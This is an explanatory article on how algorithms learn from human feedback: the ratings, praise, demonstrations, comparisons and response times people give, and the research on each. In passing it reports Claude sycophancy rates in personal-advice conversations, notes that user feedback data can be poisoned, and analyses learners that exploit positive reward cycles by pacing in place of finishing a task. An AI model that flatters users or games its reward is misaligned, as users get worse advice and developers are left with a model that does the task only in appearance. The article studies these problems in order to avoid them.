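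An edit is probably the most informative of these signals, because it works like a correction. A follow-up question is harder to interpret, since it may mean the answer was confusing or interesting. Acceptance has the same weakness as a thumbs-up, because people also accept mistakes they don't notice. Casper and colleagues add that data from users can be biased, or even deliberately poisoned.

### Who can judge the answer?

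Most people can judge **everyday writing**, such as an email or a short story, so comparisons are a sensible default. The main limit is that people's tastes differ. Casper and colleagues report agreement rates of 63% to 77% in three well-known projects, and when people disagree, a single reward model learns the majority's preference. Personalised reward models are meant to avoid this.

**Specialist advice** is harder to judge, because a rater may not notice what makes an answer good or bad. Casper and colleagues cite a study in which people with unlimited time missed more than half of the critical errors in summaries. They also show how comparisons can favour the answer that raters value less on average. Suppose a rater always values a plain answer at 1, and values an expert answer at 10 the 40% of the time they recognise its quality and at 0 otherwise. The rater will choose the plain answer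 60% of the time, even though they value the expert answer at 4 on average. Scores would reveal this difference if raters could give them consistently.

A rubric breaks quality down into a list of specific criteria. Specialists can write or check the list without reading every answer, because a language model marks each answer against it. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), training on checklists clearly beat training on a judge's overall scores. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) wrote out what to reward for each prompt separately. Three people then compared 150 pairs of answers without knowing which model had written them. The majority preferred the trained model in 50.7% of cases and the original in 8.7%. The raters were not experts, so their preferences can't show whether specialist answers became more accurate. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* warns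 that rubrics depend heavily on the quality of the model applying them.

Personal advice poses a different problem, because the user knows the situation best but may also want a particular answer. Willison, a software developer, quotes 2026 figures from Anthropic on conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance. An automatic classifier found sycophancy in 9% of these conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. A thumbs-up is probably least trustworthy in conversations like these.

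For **code with tests**, most of the feedback should come from the tests. People are still needed to find problems the tests don't cover, which can include security flaws, but they aren't always good at it. Casper and colleagues cite a study in which people missed security flaws that an AI assistant had introduced into their code.

**Long agent tasks** combine all these difficulties. An agent may take hundreds of steps, and few raters will read them all. If the task has a checkable result, developers can check that instead of the steps, as Chang and colleagues did by testing finished code.

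Otherwise, it helps to give people something shorter to judge. *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (2026) studies how agents can repair harm they have done on a user's computer. People compare repair plans, and a reward model learns from their choices which considerations matter most in each situation.

An agent's final report can also be too long to judge quickly. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) trained a model to write a separate rubric for each research question, using people's choices between reports as the reward. These rubrics predicted people's choices better than general rubrics written by humans, but were right only about 65% of the time when the model learned from those choices alone.

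## How do people praise and criticise a learner, and how should an algorithm read it?

A person training a robot live praises and criticises it while it is still moving, whereas a user who clicks thumbs-up on a chatbot's answer has usually seen the whole answer. The robot receives this feedback only as a number. Studies of how people teach have shown where the obvious interpretation, treating that number as reward, goes wrong, and researchers have used these findings to build several alternatives.

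### Why pacing can pay better than arriving

Suppose a robot is carrying a glass to a table three steps away. Its owner gives +1 for each step towards the table and −0.5 for each step back, and the trip ends when the robot arrives. Walking straight there earns 3. But a robot that stops one step short can step back and then forward again for a gain of 0.5. If it does this ten times before finishing, it earns 8, and if it never finishes, its total can grow without limit.

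This is a positive reward cycle, a series of actions that brings the learner back to where it started with a net gain. Making later rewards count less helps only if the discount is steep. In this example, the robot prefers arriving to repeating the cycle only if each step of delay cuts a reward to about 82% of its value or less. At that rate, a reward twenty steps away is worth about 2% of its full value, so the robot would be too short-sighted for most tasks.

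Ng, Harada and Russell's potential-based shaping removes the incentive to pace, because it rewards only changes in the potential, the number assigned to each situation. With discounting, the formula is:

added reward = γ × potential of the new situation − potential of the old situation

Here γ is the fraction of its value that a reward keeps for each step of delay. If γ is 0.9 and the potential is minus the number of steps left, the potential rises from −3 to 0 on the way to the table. The three steps then earn 1.2, 1.1 and 1, which add up to exactly 3 after discounting. A robot that takes one step forward, goes back (which earns −0.7) and then walks to the table also collects 3, and so does one that paces forever. Each later potential is added once and subtracted once, so they cancel and only the starting point affects the total.

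Human feedback rarely has this form, because the owner would have to balance all praise with exactly the right amount of criticism. In *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020) note that the method needs a well-defined potential, which arbitrary advice doesn't supply. They found that an earlier attempt to accept any advice without changing the best policy failed, and they proposed an alternative, PIES, that succeeded. Bahrpeyma (2026) points out in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that the classical guarantee also requires a potential that doesn't change over time. People's feedback, however, shifts during training.

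There is a more basic problem when the owner's feedback is the only reward. If that feedback were potential-based, every route would earn the same total, and the robot would have no reason to go to the table. Potential-based shaping can speed up learning of a task that already has a reward, but it can't define the task.

### People reward dogs for going in circles

A teacher who expected the learner to collect reward would avoid positive reward cycles. Ho, Littman and colleagues tested whether people avoid them in *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (2015). They asked 39 online workers to train virtual dogs to walk along a path to a house without entering the garden. In each of 24 trials, a different dog took one step, and the worker responded on a scale from a mild electric shock to a few treats.

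The researchers then added up the responses along a six-step loop in which a dog walks up the path, cuts through the garden and returns to its starting point. With each response scored from −1 to +1, the loop's total averaged +1.20 and was positive for 36 of the 39 workers. 92% of the workers said a dog would prefer two scoldings followed by four helpings of praise to nothing at all, so they weren't assuming that dogs ignore future rewards.

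Seventeen workers praised correct steps and punished incorrect ones. Another 17 praised any step that stayed on the path, even one that led away from the house, so a dog could earn endless praise by walking back and forth. Only one worker gave feedback that would have suited a dog that tries to collect rewards.

In a second experiment, 37 people each trained a single dog over eight simulated days. The dog's behaviour was scripted to improve until, on the last day, it walked the loop. This time the loop earned a positive net reward from 24 of the 37 people, and the average net reward fell to +0.67. People had started to praise correct steps less as the dog improved, although they didn't stop. Reducing praise as a learner improves can therefore accidentally stop a loop from earning a net reward, but most people didn't reduce it enough.

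In 2019, Ho, Cushman and colleagues extended this work in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, adding experiments in which people taught live learning algorithms. Some of the algorithms collected reward, while others treated feedback as a message. In all the experiments, people strongly tended to use feedback as a message. A learner that treats feedback this way infers which target behaviour would best explain the teacher's responses. If Fido gets a biscuit for stepping towards the house, he concludes that the step was correct and has no reason to go back and earn the biscuit again.

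People also seem to interpret punishment this way. In *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference*, Sarin, Ho and colleagues (2021) found that people expect a harmless punishment that sends a message to be as effective as a harmful one.

### Praise comes early and often

In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* (2006), Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal had already reported other ways human feedback differs from ordinary reward. Untrained people taught a simulated robot a new task by controlling its reward signal. They used the signal to guide what the robot did next as well as to judge what it had just done, and they gave more praise than criticism.

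When a person gives praise to encourage what a learner is about to do, an algorithm that applies feedback only to past actions rewards the wrong action. If the table-setting robot drops a fork and then turns towards the glasses, the owner may press "good" to encourage it. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm would credit that praise to dropping the fork.

Thomaz and Breazeal (2005) made three changes to a standard algorithm, based on how people had taught. *Sophie's Kitchen*, the MIT Media Lab's summary of the project, reports that agents designed around these habits learned more quickly and effectively. It also recommends showing the teacher what the agent is about to do, for example by having the agent look at an object before using it. People changed how they gave rewards as they revised their idea of how the agent worked, so an agent that is easier to understand should get more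 useful feedback.

The surplus of praise makes positive reward cycles more likely. If an average step earns more praise than criticism, a learner that maximises reward can collect more by prolonging the task. Some people praise even very poor performance. *Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding Human Feedback (UWU)* (Eggers, Dai and Gombolay, 2025) cites an earlier study in which 17% of participants kept praising an agent that was terrible at Tetris.

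Eggers and colleagues tested whether a cute robot gets even more praise. They showed 14 people recordings of a robot arm moving a soft toy, half of them clear failures. The robot's screen showed either a face with large, low-set eyes or a plainer one. Participants gave 2.65 times as much praise as criticism to the cute robot and 1.71 times as much to the plain one. The study was small, so the difference between the faces could be due to chance, but both versions got more praise than criticism.

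The proposed remedy turns some praise into criticism at random once the teacher has praised too many poor actions. In a small grid game, this helped when the simulated robot received too much praise. But the algorithm identifies poor actions by checking the game's true reward, which is unavailable in most tasks where people give feedback. A robot that had this reward could learn from it directly.

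### TAMER: a late verdict on recent actions

TAMER avoids the loop by taking the action with the highest predicted feedback instead of adding feedback up. In the example above, it predicts +1 for a step forward and −0.5 for a step back, so it walks to the table. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes TAMER as one of the first methods to resemble the way developers now train language models on human feedback.

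The algorithm still has to work out which action the teacher was judging. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) reports that people usually respond 0.2 to 0.8 seconds after the event. By then, a robot may have started another action. TAMER therefore divides each response among recent actions. Each action's share is the probability that the teacher's delay matches the time since that action.

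Suppose the owner presses "good", every movement takes 0.3 seconds, and any delay between 0.2 and 0.8 seconds is equally likely.

| Movement | Time before the press | Share of the credit |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching over the table | 0.9 to 0.6 seconds | 1/3 |
| Lowering the glass | 0.6 to 0.3 seconds | 1/2 |
| Letting go | 0.3 to 0 seconds | 1/6 |

Letting go gets the smallest share because the owner could hardly have reacted to it yet. The original TAMER adjusts its predictions until their weighted sum matches the owner's response. *Deep TAMER*, by Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues (2017), instead shifts the prediction for each movement towards the response, with the largest shift for the movement that has the largest share. It also replaces TAMER's simple linear model with a neural network that can learn from screen images, and stores the responses so that the network can learn from each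 one many times.

Nine people used Deep TAMER to teach an agent the Atari game Bowling, giving about 1,000 responses each in 15 minutes. After seven minutes, the agents' average score was higher than their trainers', and by the end it was higher than a professional game tester's. Six of the nine agents outplayed their own trainers. The original TAMER, with another nine trainers, learned nothing useful from the same images.

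In this game, the feedback delay that the algorithm assumed affected how well agents learned. Trainers tended to wait until they saw how many pins had fallen, 2 to 4 seconds after the decisive action. Agents learned better when the algorithm spread credit evenly over the previous 4 seconds than when it concentrated credit on the most recent moments, as earlier work had suggested. Developers should therefore measure the delay in their own task, because an algorithm that assumes a delay based on reaction times alone can credit the wrong actions.

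People who teach successfully in experiments may also be better teachers than most. In *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2020), 498 people trained TAMER agents to play Super Mario. The researchers excluded another 63, most of them because they hadn't fully understood the instructions, had got stuck and alternated praise and criticism at random, or had interrupted their family members.

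### Policy shaping: a label that may be wrong

TAMER takes the size of each response seriously, but a person in a hurry may mean only "right" or "wrong", and may press the wrong button. In 2013, Griffith and colleagues introduced policy shaping, which allows for both. Their algorithm, Advise, treats each response as a label that is correct with probability C, the teacher's consistency. Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2021), in *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, give its formula:

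probability that an action is right = C^Δ ÷ (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ)

Δ is the number of times the teacher has approved of the action in that situation, minus the number of times they have disapproved. If C is 0.8, a right action is four times as likely to get approval as a wrong one, so each net approval multiplies the odds that the action is right by four. Two net approvals make the odds 16 to 1, or a probability of 0.94. Ten approvals and eight disapprovals give the same result, because the disapprovals cancel eight of the approvals.

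The algorithm then multiplies this probability by the agent's own probability of choosing the action, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Suppose practice has led the robot to put the glass at the edge 70% of the time and further back 30% of the time. The owner has approved of the back twice and disapproved of the edge once, so the probabilities from feedback are 0.94 for the back and 0.2 for the edge. With the combined probabilities, the robot chooses the back 67% of the time. Feedback doesn't change the reward, so it can't create a positive reward cycle.

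*Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019) reports that Advise beat other methods with simulated feedback and that a later study confirmed it worked with human trainers. The simulated tests favoured Advise, because a program can make random errors at exactly the rate assumed in the algorithm.

When the trainers are people, someone has to choose a value for C, the trainer's consistency. If C is really 0.6, two net approvals justify a probability of only 0.69 that the action is right, and an algorithm that assumes 0.8 will be far too confident. *Reinforcement Learning with Feedback from Multiple Humans with Diverse Skills* (2021) instead estimates each trainer's consistency during learning. *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) builds on the same formula for feedback from crowds.

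A better estimate of C doesn't help with a mistake the teacher repeats. The workers who praised every step on the path would also have praised a dog walking away from the house. After five such approvals, the formula with C at 0.8 gives a probability of 0.999 that walking away is right. Like reward-rational choice, the formula treats each repetition of a mistake as new evidence.

Advise also counts labels separately for each combination of situation and action. This is practical on a small grid, but a robot with a camera almost never sees the same image twice.

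### The same step earns praise or criticism

TAMER and policy shaping assume that a teacher's response to an action doesn't depend on how good the learner already is. MacGlashan and colleagues tested this with another virtual dog, which had to reach a goal quickly without crossing a forbidden area. They told online workers that their dog was "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task, and the dog behaved accordingly in its first two attempts. A bad dog walked straight through the forbidden area, an alright dog avoided it by a roundabout route, and a good dog took the shortest permitted route.

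On the third attempt, every dog took the roundabout route. The table shows how workers responded to the first step of that route, on a scale from −50 to 50.

| Dog's earlier behaviour | Mean response | Median response |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 | +24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

The teacher praised the same step when it was an improvement and criticised it when it wasn't. An algorithm that assumes a step always gets the same feedback would treat the teacher as inconsistent.

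MacGlashan and colleagues argue that people's feedback resembles advantage, which measures how much better an action is than the learner's usual behaviour and so can change sign as the learner improves. Suppose the expected total reward is 4 if the robot puts the glass at the edge of the table, 6 in the middle and 8 at the back. The middle has an advantage of about +2 when the robot nearly always chooses the edge, but about −2 once it nearly always chooses the back. The advantage of the back falls towards zero as the robot adopts it, which matches people's tendency to praise a habit less once the learner has it.

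The workers' feedback didn't match the formula exactly. An alright dog that takes its usual route has an advantage of zero, so a teacher who followed the formula would have stayed neutral, but workers clearly criticised it. The formula also predicts more criticism for the good dog than for the alright one. On average, workers criticised the alright dog more, although that difference could be due to chance. They may have expected the dog to improve by its third attempt. The experiment is strong evidence that feedback depends on the learner's skill, but weaker evidence that it equals advantage.

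### COACH: a measure of improvement

Many reinforcement learning algorithms already use advantage. In an actor-critic algorithm, one part (the actor) chooses actions, and another part (the critic) estimates whether they turned out better or worse than usual. MacGlashan and colleagues' algorithm, COACH, replaces the critic with the teacher:

change to the policy = learning rate × feedback × gradient of log(probability of the action)

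The gradient is the change to the policy's settings that makes the chosen action more likely. Positive feedback moves the policy in that direction, negative feedback moves it in the opposite direction, and silence leaves it unchanged. In the simplest policy with two options and a learning rate of 1, one "+1" raises the probability of putting the glass at the back from 50% to 62%. If the robot already does so 90% of the time, a "+1" raises the probability only to 91%.

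If the teacher's feedback equals advantage on average, COACH reaches a policy that no small change can improve, though a very different policy might still be better. The guarantee also holds if the teacher is equally generous to every action in a given situation. Common actions get the extra praise more often, but each response changes their probability less, and the two effects cancel on average. The guarantee no longer holds if the teacher is kinder about some mistakes than others in the same situation.

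COACH handles delay by applying each response to the action taken a fixed time earlier and, with decreasing strength, to the actions before it. MacGlashan and colleagues let the trainer choose how far back the credit should go. On a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot that chose an action every 33 milliseconds, the credit from ordinary responses halved for about every half second further back in time. A special +4 reward also credited actions from several minutes earlier, so the trainer could reward a whole sequence at once.

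The TurtleBot learned five behaviours with COACH, such as following a ball, in less than two minutes each. With TAMER, it learned only the three simplest and tended to forget them. The researchers showed why by using TAMER to train a robot to stay still whenever it saw a ball and move forward if it saw only a cylinder. They first gave it many quick rewards for staying still, then trained it to move forward. When it saw both objects, it correctly stayed still, but after the trainer gave it a single reward, it moved forward. TAMER had been predicting a large reward for staying still, so one small reward lowered that prediction below the one for moving. In COACH, by contrast, any praise makes the praised action more likely.

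This comparison favoured COACH because the only trainer was one of COACH's inventors, who deliberately used the teaching strategies it was built for. The comparison shows that TAMER can unlearn good behaviour when praise fades, but it doesn't show how often that happens with ordinary teachers.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, by Arumugam, Lee and colleagues (2019), extended COACH to neural networks. Their agent learned tasks in Minecraft directly from screen images, with 10 to 15 minutes of human feedback. They made it always choose its most likely action, because trainers found random behaviour hard to judge. But the theory requires some randomness. Without it, the agent keeps getting praise for what it already does and never tries the alternatives, so a trainer's generosity no longer cancels out.

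### Four readings of the same feedback

The owner in the earlier example gives +1 for each step towards the table and −0.5 for each step back. Once the robot walks forward reliably, the owner loses interest and gives only +0.2 for a step forward.

| How the algorithm reads feedback | Response to +1 and −0.5 | Response when praise fades to +0.2 | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward to collect | Paces back and forth | Walks to the table, because a round trip now loses 0.3 | Praise for progress outweighs criticism for going back |
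| Verdict on the action (TAMER) | Walks to the table | May switch to any action with a prediction above 0.2 | The teacher's standards change |
| Fallible label (policy shaping) | Becomes more likely to step forward | Counts the weaker praise in full and becomes more certain | The teacher repeats the same mistake |
| Advantage (COACH) | Becomes more likely to step forward | Becomes slightly more likely to step forward | The teacher keeps praising mediocre habits |

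The fading praise happens to correct the reward-collecting robot's behaviour, but it can harm the TAMER robot's, which was good at first. An algorithm that works well with a teacher early on may therefore do badly once the teacher's behaviour changes.

The order changes again if the owner praises a rough attempt and later demands better. Suppose the owner approves five times when the robot puts the glass in the middle of the table, then starts to disapprove because the robot can now reach the back. Policy shaping needs five disapprovals to return to even odds on the middle, while COACH starts moving away from it after the first. But if the five approvals were sound and the sixth response was accidental, policy shaping is safer because the earlier approvals outweigh the mistake.

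Zhang and colleagues report that in tests with simulated feedback, the convergence of these algorithms depended critically on whether the feedback matched their assumptions. Any of the four can therefore look best in a simulation that generates the feedback it assumes. Before choosing one, a developer could ask a few people to respond to the same recorded action from a beginner and from a skilled agent. If the responses differ, it is a poor assumption that people judge an action the same way whatever the learner's skill.

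### Reward makes a comeback

The most successful recent system treats feedback as reward. In *GUIDE*, Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2024) had 50 untrained people teach agents to play a bowling game, a treasure hunt and hide-and-seek. Participants rated the agent continuously by moving a mouse pointer up and down, and the algorithm added each rating to the game's own reward. After ten minutes of feedback, a model trained on the ratings took over rating from the person.

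In the two harder games, GUIDE's success rate was up to 40 percentage points higher than that of an improved version of Deep TAMER. The methods performed about equally in bowling. But GUIDE also learned from the game's reward, which the Deep TAMER version didn't use, so the result doesn't show that it's better to treat the ratings as reward.

The design of the games probably protected GUIDE from positive reward cycles. In the treasure hunt and hide-and-seek, the agent lost 1 point for every step and gained 10 for reaching its target. Ratings ranged from −1 to 1, so even constant top ratings could only cancel the step penalty. A bowling game has a fixed number of rolls, so the agent could not prolong it. A developer adding human ratings to a task's reward could copy this safeguard by making the penalty for each step at least as large as the highest possible rating.

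GUIDE's reward model still gives a rating the same meaning throughout a session. *Pref-GUIDE* (Ji and Chen, 2025) examined the ratings from all 50 people and found that the same person often gave very different scores to nearly identical behaviour at different times. Ji and Chen suggest that people reward exploration at first and later expect results. That explanation fits the experiment with the bad, alright and good dogs, although tiredness or inattention could also produce inconsistent ratings.

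The algorithm compares ratings only with others from about the same time. It takes ten consecutive clips, which cover about five seconds, and turns their ratings into 45 comparisons, treating ratings that differ by less than 5% of the scale as a tie. A learner's skill hardly changes in five seconds, so the teacher's current expectations affect all ten ratings about equally and mostly cancel out in the comparisons. COACH similarly measures actions against the learner's usual behaviour.

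Ji and Chen used the comparisons to train a new reward model for the stage after the person had left. With feedback from the 15 people who had scored highest on a set of cognitive tests, the agents did better than GUIDE's in all three games. They did worse when the five-second limit was dropped, which supports the idea that standards drift. With feedback from all 50 people, however, the method did slightly worse than GUIDE in the treasure hunt. Comparing nearby ratings can correct for a slow drift in a teacher's standards, but not for careless ratings.

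A second version trained a separate model for each person and decided each comparison by a vote of all 50 models. It gave the best results overall, and in the two harder games its agents beat agents trained on rewards that experts designed by hand. Voting worked here because everyone wanted the agent to find the treasure or catch its opponent. In a household, the same vote could overrule the one owner who wants the glasses kept well back from the edge.

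## What do people do when they demonstrate or compare?

Like praise and criticism, demonstrations and comparisons reflect people's habits as teachers. Standard algorithms assume, often wrongly, that people demonstrate a task by doing it as well as they can and compare two clips by how much reward each one contains.

### Showing a task and doing it

Suppose a robot knows that it may walk on the garden path but doesn't know whether it may walk on the lawn, and it watches its owner cross the garden. If the lawn is allowed, an owner who just wants to get across is equally likely to take either route. If the lawn is off limits, the owner always takes the path. A robot that starts out 50% sure that the lawn is allowed becomes certain of it if the owner walks on the lawn. If the owner takes the path, the robot becomes only 67% sure that the lawn is off limits.

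An owner who knows that the robot is learning can work this out and walk on the lawn on purpose. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2026), in *Showing versus Doing*, a paper they first presented in 2016, describe this kind of teaching with a formula:

probability of a demonstration = (learner's belief in the truth after seeing it)^α ÷ the sum of the same quantity over all possible demonstrations

α measures how hard the teacher tries to be informative. Suppose the lawn is allowed. The robot assigns the truth a probability of 1 if the owner walks on the lawn and 1/3 if the owner takes the path. The owner therefore chooses the lawn 50% of the time at α = 0, 75% at α = 1 and more than 99% at α = 5.

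Ho and colleagues ran two experiments with 60 online workers each. In one, workers moved across a small grid to one of three possible goals. One group earned a bonus for reaching the goal, and a second group earned a bonus if a partner could find the goal after seeing their moves. Reaching the goal already revealed where it was, but the second group still tended to take routes that ruled out the other goals. They did this in an average of 1.8 out of 3 trials, compared with 1.1 for the first group.

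The other experiment used orange, purple and cyan tiles, and each colour could be safe or carry a 2-point penalty. People who were just doing the task took efficient routes to the goal. Those who were teaching passed through several safe colours, stayed on coloured tiles when plain ones were available, and looped around where two safe colours met. On average, they returned to a tile they had already visited 1.38 times, compared with 0.10 times for the others. Extra steps on safe tiles carried no penalty, so people may exaggerate less when a demonstration takes real effort.

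The detours helped the learner. A standard algorithm that infers rewards from demonstrations learned the true rewards better from people who were teaching, even though it assumes that the demonstrator is just doing the task. An algorithm that only copies actions might not benefit, since it would copy the detours too.

### Should the robot expect a lesson?

If people teach on purpose, it seems sensible to build a robot that expects them to. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, the source of the lawn example, Milli and Dragan (2019) asked what happens when the robot is wrong about its teacher.

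A robot that assumes its owner is teaching expects the owner to walk on the lawn if that is allowed. When the owner takes the path, the robot becomes certain that the lawn is off limits. That is correct if the owner is teaching, but an owner who was just crossing the garden may have picked the path by chance. The opposite mistake is milder, because a robot that takes a teaching owner literally is only 67% sure that the lawn is off limits when it could have been certain, so it still has a reason to check.

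Milli and Dragan proved a ranking of the pairings that holds whenever the person and the robot share the same goal, although neighbouring pairings can tie. The best pairing is a person who teaches and a robot that expects teaching, followed by a person who teaches and a literal robot, then a literal person and a literal robot, and finally a literal person and a robot that expects teaching. The first pairing does at least as well as the second, and the third at least as well as the fourth, because a robot with the right model of its person does at least as well as one with the wrong model. The second does at least as well as the third because teaching, by definition, helps a literal robot at least as much as not teaching does.

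They then tested both robots on the demonstrations from the coloured-tile experiment. As the theory predicts, the robot that expected a lesson did worst with people who were just doing the task. But the literal robot also did slightly better than the other robot with people who were trying to teach, although that difference could be due to chance.

One reason is that the teaching model was the better description of only 70% of the people who set out to teach. When Milli and Dragan simulated a population with that mix, the accuracy of the robot that assumed people were teaching fell by about ten percentage points, to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. The literal robot was still less accurate, so real people must also depart from the model in other ways.

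A more realistic model of people didn't fix the problem, and **a model that predicts behaviour better can even make the robot's conclusions worse**. Suppose three people care about the glasses and six care about the forks, but the robot assumes that both groups are equally common. A third of each group gives a demonstration that fits either preference. If the robot's model uses exactly those rates, the robot concludes that such a demonstration is equally likely to have come from either group. If the model wrongly puts the fork group's rate at two thirds, the robot concludes that the demonstration is twice as likely to have come from the fork group, which happens to be correct because that group is twice as large.

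The evidence so far favours telling people that the robot is learning from them and then taking their demonstrations literally, but that evidence comes from one set of small grid tasks.

### Two ways to judge a clip

Most algorithms that learn from comparisons assume that people judge a clip by its partial return, which is the sum of the rewards within the clip. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people judge by regret, or how far the clip falls short of the best possible behaviour. When actions have predictable results, the formula is:

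regret = best total available at the start − (reward in the clip + best total still available at the end)

Suppose a robot loses 1 point for every step, gains 1 for each napkin it picks up, and gains 50 when it reaches the table with a glass. It starts five steps from the table, so it can score at most 45, by walking straight there. Each clip shows three steps.

| | Walks away and picks up two napkins | Walks towards the table |
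|---|---|---|
| Reward in the clip | −1 | −3 |
| Best total still available | 42 | 48 |
| Regret | 4 | 0 |

The napkin clip is 2 points better by partial return, and the other clip is 4 points better by regret. Under the Bradley-Terry formula with β = 1, a person who judges by partial return picks the napkin clip 88% of the time, and a person who judges by regret picks the other clip 98% of the time.

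In a more dramatic example from Knox and colleagues, one clip ends just before a speeding car hits a wall, and another shows a car escaping a crash with a scrape. Only the second clip includes a loss of reward, so the car that is about to crash has the higher partial return. The two measures also treat luck differently. Buying a winning lottery ticket has a high partial return, but it still counts as a mistake under regret if the odds were bad.

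### People are closer to regret

Knox and colleagues tested which model fits people better. They taught 50 online workers a delivery game in which a van earns or loses money, then collected 1,812 comparisons of short clips. They measured each model's prediction error on a scale where a coin toss scores 0.69 and lower is better. Regret fit better, with a score of 0.57 against 0.62 for partial return, but neither model predicted individual answers well. The typical probability assigned to a person's actual answer was roughly 57% for regret and 54% for partial return.

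The researchers also used the comparisons to train reward functions. The regret model led to near-perfect driving more often than the partial return model with about 18 to 90 comparisons, and both models always did with 180 or more. The test was generous to partial return, because the researchers had collected some of the comparisons only to help it. Without those comparisons, the partial return model led to worse driving than choosing actions at random.

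Regret's advantage over partial return will probably be smaller elsewhere. The workers knew exactly what everything in the game was worth, and the researchers removed people who had understood it poorly. Regret also assumes that people can recognise the best behaviour, which is harder in an unfamiliar task. Instructions could matter too, since telling people to judge only what they see, as in the 2017 Atari experiments, pushes them towards partial return.

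### Mistaking advantage for reward

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) shows that if people judge by regret but the algorithm assumes partial return, the algorithm learns each action's advantage over the best possible behaviour and wrongly treats it as reward. In the napkin example, a step towards the table has an advantage of 0, while a step away has an advantage of −2, or −1 if the robot picks up a napkin.

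This does no harm if the algorithm learns the numbers exactly. The robot can collect at most 0, which it gets by walking straight to the table. It may even learn faster, because each step's score immediately shows whether the step was right.

But comparisons between clips of equal length can't determine the numbers, since adding the same amount to every step changes both clips equally. If every number is 1.5 too high, a step towards the table gains 1.5 points and a step back loses 0.5, which creates a positive reward cycle. If the numbers are too low, every step loses points, and the robot may rush to end a task that it should continue. The same problem exists even when people do judge by partial return, because their comparisons can't show whether each step loses a point or gains one.

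In practice the damage was rare, at least with simulated comparisons. Only 75 of 1,080 training runs on small grids gave different results for adding up the learned scores and for taking the action with the highest score. In 73 of those 75, the direction of the difference depended on whether the robot could gain by going in circles, as the researchers had predicted.

A developer who is confident that people judge by regret can avoid the problem by having the robot take the highest-scoring action, much as TAMER does with praise. Another option is to include clips that continue past the end of the task, where every further step earns nothing. This brings the scores closer to the right level but doesn't fully correct them.

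Language-model developers have largely avoided the problem by accident. Knox and colleagues point out that the usual method scores each answer separately and doesn't add up scores over a conversation, so it makes no difference whether the score is a reward or an advantage. The distinction would matter if a developer used the same scores to train a model over many turns.

### What a quick answer reveals

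A comparison shows which clip a person prefers but not by how much. Response time can help, because people usually decide faster when they have a strong preference.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time*, use a standard model from psychology called the drift-diffusion model. It treats a decision as evidence that builds up, with random fluctuations, until it reaches a threshold for one option or the other. A larger difference in reward makes the evidence build faster. If choosing A counts as +1 and choosing B as −1, the model implies that:

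difference in reward = threshold × average choice ÷ average decision time

The table shows what the model predicts with a threshold of 1.

| Difference in reward | How often the person picks the better option | Average decision time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.00 |
| 1 | 88% | 0.76 |
| 2 | 98.2% | 0.48 |
| 3 | 99.8% | 0.33 |

A developer would need hundreds of answers to tell a difference of 2 from a difference of 3 using choices alone, but decision time falls by almost a third between the two. Response times therefore help most when preferences are strong. Li and colleagues found that when preferences were weak, timing added little but did no harm.

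Li and colleagues fitted the drift-diffusion model to people in three existing datasets, then simulated those people answering new questions. In all three, the algorithm found the person's favourite option more reliably when it used response times. But the simulated people followed the model exactly, so this is weak evidence about real people. Li and colleagues also warn that response times may be unreliable with crowdworkers, whose attention varies.

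Later methods relax some of the assumptions of Li and colleagues' algorithm, which chooses its own questions and assumes a simple linear reward. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, adapted the idea to neural networks and to comparisons that a developer has already collected. They proved that, for linear rewards, the error grows exponentially with the size of the rewards when a method uses only choices, and far more slowly when it also uses response times. Their tests used synthetic and partly synthetic data. *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (2025) presents a method that also works with other models of how people decide.

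*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Metz and colleagues, 2025) assumes much less about timing. It compares response times only within a group of similar answers, such as those from one person, and uses only the order of those times. If someone answers one question in 1.2 seconds and another in 2.3, it treats the quicker answer as the stronger preference. Because the comparison stays within a group, a naturally slow reader doesn't seem indifferent to everything. In simulations, the method matched training on choices alone with only 61% to 83% as many comparisons.

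The method didn't work with real response times when Kaufmann and colleagues tested it on a dataset in which 227 crowdworkers compared language-model answers. The times gave no useful information about strength of preference, though the workers had also been explaining and categorising their choices, which may have hidden any connection. Agreement between workers was a better guide. Treating comparisons on which more of the four workers agreed as stronger preferences raised the reward model's score on a separate benchmark by 3 points. Asking workers whether their preference was slight or clear added only 0.6 points, which could be due to chance. For long texts, collecting several workers' opinions seems better than timing one worker.

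### Training people to fit the model

A developer can try to make people behave more like the algorithm's model of them, instead of improving the model. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tested this with the same delivery game. They showed people each clip's partial return or regret, trained them to calculate one of the two, or changed only the wording of the question. The standard question was "Which path do you prefer?" They asked which path had "better immediate outcomes" to encourage people to judge by partial return, and which path reflected "better decision-making" to encourage them to judge by regret.

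| What the researchers changed | Target | Did people's choices fit the target better? | Did the learned reward improve? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed the figure for each clip | Partial return | Yes | Yes |
| | Regret | Yes | Yes |
| Trained people in the same game | Partial return | Yes | No, it got worse |
| | Regret | Yes | Yes |
| Trained people, then switched to a new game | Partial return | Yes | Yes |
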